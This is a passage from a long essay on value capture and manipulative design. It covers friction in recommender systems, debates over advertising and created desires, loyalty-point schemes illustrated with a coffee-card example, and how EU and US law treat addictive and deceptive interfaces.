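Buijsman and colleagues recommend positive friction, a design term for deliberate interruptions that make people notice what they are doing. They take the idea partly from research on privacy settings, where a pause is supposed to help people decide in line with their values. They hope friction will reveal unnoticed shifts in values so that people can judge those shifts, and they call for more research on how well it supports reflection.

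In the model of the two selves, a pause could help by returning some decisions to the reflective self, which lowers *p*. Reducing *p* from 0.75 to 0.5 in the example above would shorten a visit from eight items to six and double the user's net benefit, from 2 to 4. The company would see the 25% drop in engagement but not the user's gain.

A pause alone gives the photographer back control while she still wants likes, so the interruption would have to include a question. "Are you sure you want to continue?" would not help. A question such as "Which of this month's pictures would you keep if nobody else could see them?" would prompt her to answer for her standard, as Westlund's test requires, and to notice that it has changed. It is also about photographs rather than a list of values. If the system asked it every day, she would come to treat it as another prompt to dismiss.

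Buijsman and colleagues propose combining friction with systems that adapt to each user's values, so that the system changes rather than the person. They reason that no user could consciously approve every small shift in her values if the system's were very different from her own. But the two proposals work against each other, because a system that closely fits the photographer's present values will give her fewer occasions to question them.

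### The case against intervening

Every option above gives designers some influence over how people form their values, and there are reasons not to trust them with it. In *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) interviewed 10 people who build recommender systems and 20 who use them, on Chinese platforms for local services such as restaurants. The two groups meant different things by words such as "fairness", and users thought the practitioners' efforts on privacy and trustworthiness fell short. A team trying to promote its users' values could easily promote its own instead, while using the same words for them.

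In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) objects to steering people towards outcomes that experts consider good. He thinks people find out what is true and worthwhile by adapting separately to their own circumstances, and that AI which nudges everyone at once would suppress this. For example, if an app had quietly steered every climber towards elegance as the healthier goal, those who flourish on the difficulty scale would have lost something, and Nguyen would have had less reason to discover elegance for himself. Koralus wants AI systems to ask good questions and leave the answers to the user.

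Defenders of nudging often argue that influence is inevitable because every choice has to be presented in some way. Koralus answers that this doesn't make deliberate design inevitable, since many old cities have layouts that nobody planned. His answer works well for nudging by governments, which can often leave things alone. It is weaker for a feed, because someone at the company chose how much a reply counts toward a post's ranking, and that choice stays in place if the company declines to consider users' values.

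Another objection is that some of what looks like harm is learning. Allcott and colleagues note that habit formation alone needn't make people worse off, because it may reflect something they have learned or invested in. A man who spends more time each month on videos about repairing clocks may be learning a craft. His viewing record would resemble that of someone who can't stop watching, so a designer who discouraged both would harm him. This is a strong objection to penalties and automatic limits, but a weaker one to asking him a question he can answer in a sentence.

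Leaving users alone isn't always respectful either. Stray and colleagues ask what a system should do if it can infer that a user has an eating disorder and she asks for dieting videos that are likely to make her worse. Most of us would want the company to refuse, despite her request. That case involves a recognised illness and evidence of serious harm, but the photographer's involves neither. The company can justify hiding the photographer's counts for a month and asking what she noticed, but it has no right to decide that she should go back to photographing rope.

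## Marketing, the creation of desires, and what the law forbids

A shoe company profits when people care more about shoes, so it has a motive to change what they want. Economists and philosophers were arguing about that motive decades before social media feeds existed, and their arguments apply to scores as well as advertisements.

### Wants that production creates

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, the economist Galbraith (1958) argued that production in a rich country creates many of the wants it satisfies. One family's new car makes the neighbours want one, and advertising creates such wants on purpose. He therefore rejected a common defence of economic growth, that a country should produce more because people want more, since production cannot be justified by wants that it created.

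Suppose a household wants ten things and owns eight. A company invents two more, advertises them and sells them to the household, which now owns ten of the twelve things it wants and is still two short. Galbraith thought that people in this position may be no better off than before. He also thought that wants created by advertising can't be very urgent, because a hungry man wants food without seeing an advertisement for it.

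The best-known reply accepts that producers create wants but denies that this makes those wants unimportant. In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, Friedrich Hayek (1961) argued that people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. He would not have wanted to read Jane Austen, for example, if nobody had written novels. Schools try to give children a taste for literature, and employ writers to help. Hayek concluded that if a want were unimportant because producers had created it, all art would be unimportant.

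Hayek's reply anticipates Nguyen's view that a value isn't bad just because it came from outside. Nguyen got his love of jazz from a friend, much as Hayek got his love of Austen from her books. But Hayek was defending learned wants in general and had no reason to ask what people do with a want once they have it. Nguyen asks whether they adapt it to themselves, so he can accept everything Hayek says about literature and still object to the way the photographer came to be guided by likes.

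A narrower form of Galbraith's argument also holds. The household gained a new pleasure if its two new things were novels, but much less if it bought them only to keep up with the neighbours. An image-sharing app makes people want likes and then supplies them. Whether this leaves the photographer better off depends on what a like gives her beyond relief from wanting it.

Hayek's second argument was that no producer can determine what people want, because each one competes with all the others and people also learn from their neighbours. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately decide what consumers will want. Apps weaken this argument but don't defeat it. Rival sellers now reach the photographer through a ranking that one company controls, and she sees her friends' pictures with like counts attached. She can still leave the app or find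 a teacher elsewhere. But value capture doesn't require anyone to determine what she wants.

### Whether an advertised desire is the buyer's own

In *Advertising and Behavior Control*, Arrington (1982) defended advertisers using Hayek's point that learned desires can be our own. To pick out the desires that aren't, he borrowed Frankfurt's test, by which a desire is the consumer's own unless she repudiates it. In his example, a man sees an advertisement for a hair dye and suddenly wants to look young again. The advertisement caused the desire, but the man is glad to have it, so it is his. Arrington repudiates his desire for a steak sauce whose advertisement has played so often that he can't forget the name. He thinks the hair dye is the normal case, since people buy advertised products again and again without regret.

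He also denies that advertisers usually control anyone. A controller, in his sense, tries to secure every condition needed to make someone act. An advertiser relies on wishes that people already have, such as the wish to be young, and only links a product to those wishes.

Roger Crisp answered him in 1987 with *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, which argues that persuasive advertising removes the possibility of decision. Suppose the hair-dye advertisement shows a grey-haired man using the product and then surrounded by admirers in a boardroom. A viewer buys it and says he wants to look younger. According to Crisp, the viewer's real reason is an unconscious desire for power and sex, which he couldn't accept as a good reason for buying dye. Repeat purchases aren't evidence against this, because they may only show how well the advertisement worked.

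Crisp adds that most of us want not to be manipulated without our knowledge and for no good reason. A desire is therefore acceptable only if we could still accept it once we knew how we got it. A student can learn that her education gave her a belief and go on thinking it true, but a victim of brainwashing can't. Crisp doesn't claim that the desire itself would vanish. Both philosophers discuss a New Jersey cinema that reportedly flashed invisible advertisements for ice cream during films, and Crisp thinks the customers would have gone on craving ice cream after learning the truth, while resenting the management. (James Vicary, the market researcher behind the original story, later admitted that he had too little data to show anything, so the case works only as a thought experiment.)

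Crisp's test is better than Arrington's at detecting hidden influence, but he defends it in a way that rules out counterexamples. Some people learn how an advertisement worked on them and don't mind. Crisp replies that they ought to mind, and that not minding may itself be evidence of profound manipulation. Nobody could then pass the test by not minding, even a woman who enjoys perfume advertisements as she enjoys films. Yet Crisp treats not minding as enough in the case of acting, where the audience accepts an actor's unconscious effects on it as part of the entertainment.

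Neither test detects value capture when a company is open about its methods, as with the runner who bought an app for its streaks.

### Friendship, esteem and a pair of trainers

Waide (1987), in *The making of self and world in advertising*, criticised associative advertising, which ties a product to something that isn't for sale, such as friendship, excitement or other people's esteem. An advertisement for beer might show old friends laughing round a fire. Waide asked which virtues and vices the practice encourages, and agreed with Arrington that its main fault is neither deception nor a loss of autonomy. He admitted that he would eventually need an account of what is good for people.

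The product sometimes delivers the promised esteem. If every pupil in a school has seen the same advertisements, a boy who arrives in the right trainers may find it easier to make friends. Waide thought that this happens only because of the advertising, and that "we become enforcers for the advertisers". Arrington had defended advertising on similar grounds, arguing that someone who buys a fashionable shirt to feel well dressed gets what he paid for. Both accept that the buyer gets what he wanted, but Waide also considers the harm to the boy whose parents can't afford the trainers.

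White interprets brand advertising as value capture. Nike advertises to keep its reputation as cool, and Apple to connect its products with professional success and ingenuity. A person who wants to be successful may then buy an Apple laptop without thinking about it. White says this simplifies a rich value, and that it can happen even if the advertisement never leads to a click or a sale.

Success and friendship are rich values, so brands meet Nguyen's first condition. They meet the second less well, because an image of people laughing round a fire suggests something about friendship but states nothing explicitly, and viewers can interpret it very differently. A slogan comes closer. The third condition is the hardest to meet. Someone who buys a beer because its advertisement shows that scene still chooses his friends, forgives them and misses them by his own standards. The advertisement has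 influenced one purchase, and perhaps his idea of a good evening, but it doesn't govern his reasoning about friendship.

A group can turn a brand's image into an explicit score. Pupils at the boy's school, for example, might rank each other by the model and price of their shoes. If everyone knows the ranking, a boy who uses it to decide whom to sit with may well be captured. The company helped to cause this, but the pupils created the score. Most brand advertising is better described as an attempt to shift preferences than as value capture.

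### Points, tiers and savings

Loyalty schemes come much closer to Nguyen's definition. An airline adds up a traveller's points, converts them into a tier such as Gold, and prints the tier on her card. The measure is explicit and standardised, she can't change how it works, and the company presents it as a verdict on her. Some travellers take extra flights at the end of the year just to keep their tier. That can be sensible if the upgrades are worth more than the fare, but it looks like capture if someone who once loved seeing new places now chooses holidays for the points.

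Points can distort a choice even within a few minutes. In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee and colleagues (2003) offered people a choice between a short task that earned 60 points and a slightly longer one that earned 100. The points could only be exchanged for ice cream, vanilla for 60 or pistachio for 100. People generally preferred vanilla, yet far more chose the long task than in a group that was told about the ice creams but not the points.

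Progress towards a reward also affects how often people buy. In *The Endowed Progress Effect* (2006), Nunes and Drèze gave 300 car wash customers a card that earned a free wash. Half the cards needed eight stamps. The others needed ten but came with two already on them, so both groups had to buy eight washes. Of the customers who started with no stamps, 19% completed the card, compared with 34% of those who started with two. In *The Goal-Gradient Hypothesis Resurrected* (2006), Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng found that café customers bought coffee more often as they approached a free one, then slowed down after getting it.

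The slowdown suggests that most of these customers hadn't adopted the stamps as a value. They pursued a small goal for a few weeks and then relaxed, as card players do at the end of an evening. An airline's tiers give people less chance to relax, because the count restarts each year and they can lose the status they earned the year before.

Supermarkets use a less obvious score, the saving printed on the receipt. Suppose a woman goes out for £20 of food and instead spends £40 on discounted goods with a full price of £54. The supermarket congratulates her on the receipt for saving £14. If she had stuck to her list, the receipt would have shown no saving. She has always thought of herself as thrifty and still does, but if she comes to judge her thrift by the figure on the receipt, she will spend more in order to save more, which would be application capture.

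### What advertising does to sales and to values

White also cites two older studies as evidence that online advertising often fails. In a 2009 study, about 8% of users accounted for 85% of clicks, and a 2013 study found little or no effect on people between 20 and 40. Besides the studies' age, clicks are a poor measure of success, since someone can see an advertisement without clicking on it and buy the product a week later.

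Randomised experiments measure this better. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) analysed 663 of them on Facebook, in which some users saw a campaign and a comparison group didn't. The typical campaign increased early responses, such as visits to a web page, by 29%, but outcomes such as purchases by only 5%. If 200 people in the target audience would have bought the product anyway, a 5% increase means ten more buyers. When the researchers estimated the 5% effect without using the comparison group, their better statistical method gave 24%, because Facebook shows advertisements to people who are already likely to buy. A company that doesn't run experiments can therefore easily overestimate its influence.

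Television advertising seems to be weaker still for established products. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, studied 288 brands of packaged goods. Their median estimate was that doubling a brand's advertising would raise its sales by about 1%. This counts against Crisp's claim that persuasive advertising can sell any product regardless of quality, and against Galbraith's view that producers create the demand for what they make.

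AI has made advertisements cheaper to write and somewhat better at getting clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang et al., 2025) describes a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers. Some could use a language model that Meta had trained on how well past advertisements performed, and the others had an earlier model trained to imitate good examples. The new model increased the click rate by 6.7% relative to the earlier one. The test compared two AI models and didn't measure purchases, and today's models are more capable. Still, it shows that a company can train software directly on what makes people respond, which is what Klenk means by carelessness about reasons.

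All these figures measure behaviour, and an advertisement can raise sales without changing anyone's values, as when a man who already wants a tent learns that one is half price. Advertising could also change values without raising sales. *Advertising as Capitalist Realism*, by the sociologist Michael Schudson, points out that a typical national commercial works as a general reminder, with no information about where to buy the product and no expectation of a quick response. If a thousand such commercials connect happiness with shopping, viewers might come to care more about possessions while each brand's market share stays the same. An experiment that withholds one campaign from a comparison group can't detect this, because that group still sees all the others.

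There is some direct evidence about values, mostly from children. *Children's Advertising Exposure, Advertised Product Desire, and Materialism* (Opree et al., 2014) surveyed 466 Dutch children aged 8 to 11 twice, a year apart. Those who saw more advertising at the start became more materialistic over the year, apparently because they had come to want the advertised products. The researchers didn't control what the children watched, and parents who let their children see more commercials may also have cared more about possessions. Still, the survey measured what the children thought was important, which sales figures can't show. Researchers could ask airline customers similar questions before and after they join a loyalty scheme.

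### Four rules and a coffee card

The evidence on points and streaks suggests four rules for marketers who want customers without capturing them:

1. Disclose how the scheme influences people.
2. Let customers set their own target or drop it.
3. Don't penalise people for stopping.
4. Don't score anything the product can't deliver.

Suppose a coffee chain gives one point for each pound spent. Anyone who reaches 300 points by 31 December becomes a "Gold Friend" and gets 10% off throughout the next year. The app shows a progress bar and sends a reminder in December to people who are close. A librarian expects to spend £300 at full prices next year, so gold would save her £30. On 20 December she has 260 points.

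If she now spends £40 on coffee beans worth only £15 to her, she still comes out £5 ahead, so the discount alone can explain the purchase. With 220 points, she would have to spend £80. If those beans were worth £30 to her, she would lose £20. Someone who buys them anyway has either miscalculated or wants gold status. Even then, she isn't captured unless the points start to govern her reasoning more widely, for example if she stops meeting her sister at the quiet café they both prefer because she earns no points there.

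To follow the first rule, the chain would add a line to its reminder: "We send this in December because people near the target spend more." That should satisfy Crisp, since the librarian can then decide whether to accept the influence, but it wouldn't protect someone like the runner.

The second rule would let the librarian hide the progress bar and still receive any discount she earns, which the till could apply automatically. She could also replace the bar with a target of her own, such as a monthly spending limit. A chain that refuses to allow this is relying on the pull of the score as well as the value of the discount.

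The third rule is harder to apply, because any reward for regular purchases ends when the purchases stop. It should forbid losses that are out of proportion to the purchases a customer has missed. The chain could replace its single threshold with a discount that rises by one percentage point for every 30 points, up to the same maximum of 10%.

| | Saving next year with 260 points | Saving next year with 300 points | Gain from spending the last £40 |
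|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | £0 | £30 | £30 |
| Gradual discount | £26 | £30 | £4 |

She gets 75p for each of those last pounds under the threshold, compared with 10p under the gradual discount. With the latter, she would lose little by stopping at 260, and the chain would have little reason to remind her.

The fourth rule forbids the tier's name, because the points record what she spent, and spending doesn't make her a friend of the coffee chain. "10% off" would be a duller but more accurate name. The same rule would let the supermarket print the discount on its receipts but not congratulate customers on their thrift.

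A customer could still be captured by a scheme that follows all four rules if she became attached to the points for their own sake, but the rules make that less likely and make it easier for her to change her mind. They also cost the chain money, because the threshold increases bean sales and people are less motivated by streaks they can repair. A chain that adopts the rules may therefore lose sales to one that doesn't, which is a reason to ask what the law requires of both.

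### What European law reaches

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A related ban protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. According to the Act's preamble, ordinary, lawful advertising isn't in itself harmful manipulation. An AI-written reminder about the librarian's points would fall well outside these bans.

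The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Platforms must also explain the main criteria their recommender systems use, and the largest must offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. That version could protect the photographer from some preference shifts, but she would still see the like counts. The largest platforms must assess and reduce wider risks too, including those to users' well-being. On that basis, the European Commission preliminarily found in February 2026 that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law because they were addictive.

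The coffee chain isn't an online platform, so these rules don't apply to its app, but the proposed Digital Fairness Act would. The Commission published the proposal on 11 November 2026, and at the start of December the European Parliament and the member states still had to consider it. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the act would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface. It also says the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. The act would start to apply a year after entering into force. A typical example of what the ban covers is a false claim that a product has almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026).

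Two parts of the proposal go beyond deception. Continuing to use a service would explicitly count as a commercial decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). A company could therefore break the rules by keeping someone scrolling, even if she never bought anything. Platforms would also have to let users turn off addictive features (Kitson, 2026, *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*). *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a recent proposal to protect children online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

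Even so, the librarian's scheme would probably be lawful. The chain tells her the truth about the discount, she understands it, and she can stop whenever she likes. The proposal's wording on addictive features doesn't describe her either. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank that opposes the proposal, reports that the proposal defines such features by their tendency to cause "compulsive" or "excessive" use. A person can be captured without being compulsive. The academic who guides his work by his citation count, for example, works calmly, sleeps well and could explain his plans for the year.

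### Feeds and like counts in American law

American consumer law also focuses on deception and obstruction. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had enrolled people in Prime, its subscription service, without their proper consent and made it hard to cancel. The Commission did not object to customers joining deliberately and then no longer looking for products Amazon doesn't sell.

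State laws on addictive feeds go further, but only for children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in 2024, forbids platforms to give anyone under 18 a feed ordered by personal data unless a parent consents. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the rules. California passed a similar law the same year, which also required platforms to hide like counts from children by default. That requirement was the most direct attempt in any of these laws to stop a visible score from becoming someone's standard. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand but blocked the requirement on like counts, holding that it regulates the content of speech and that California had less restrictive ways to protect children.

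Juries may have more influence than legislators. In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said the design of their apps had made her addicted as a child. Claims like hers depend on showing an injury, which the photographer would struggle to do because she is healthy, busy and pleased with her sunset photos.

### Whether the law should reach open capture

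Some critics think Europe's proposal already expects too much of individuals. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of it but argues that it leaves users to protect themselves. An off switch doesn't help a woman who judges her fitness by her streak, for example, because she doesn't want to turn it off. Her consent on the first day also does little to justify what happens in the second year, after the scheme has changed what she wants. The law can also protect consumers who haven't been deceived. European shoppers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason.

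One objection to a ban on open capture is that nobody has a clear way to limit it. ITIF complains that the Commission's definition of addictive features could describe any engaging medium, from books to television. A law against scores that come to dominate people's reasoning would be broader still, and might cover marathon times, school prizes, and a language app's streak that helped someone finally learn Spanish. Officials would also have to decide which of a contented adult's values are really hers, a question on which philosophers disagree. Hayek ended his reply to Galbraith with a similar worry that people would use the theory of created wants to justify forcing others to spend their money on approved purposes.

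The objection is convincing against any law that requires a judgement about someone's values, but less so against rules about the terms on which people can leave. A legislature could require every scheme to let customers hide their score without losing their discount, and could forbid thresholds that make the last few purchases of the year worth far more than the rest. A court could enforce both rules without asking whether the librarian ought to care about being gold. She could still watch her points if she wanted to, and if she got tired of them on 20 December, stopping would cost her £4.
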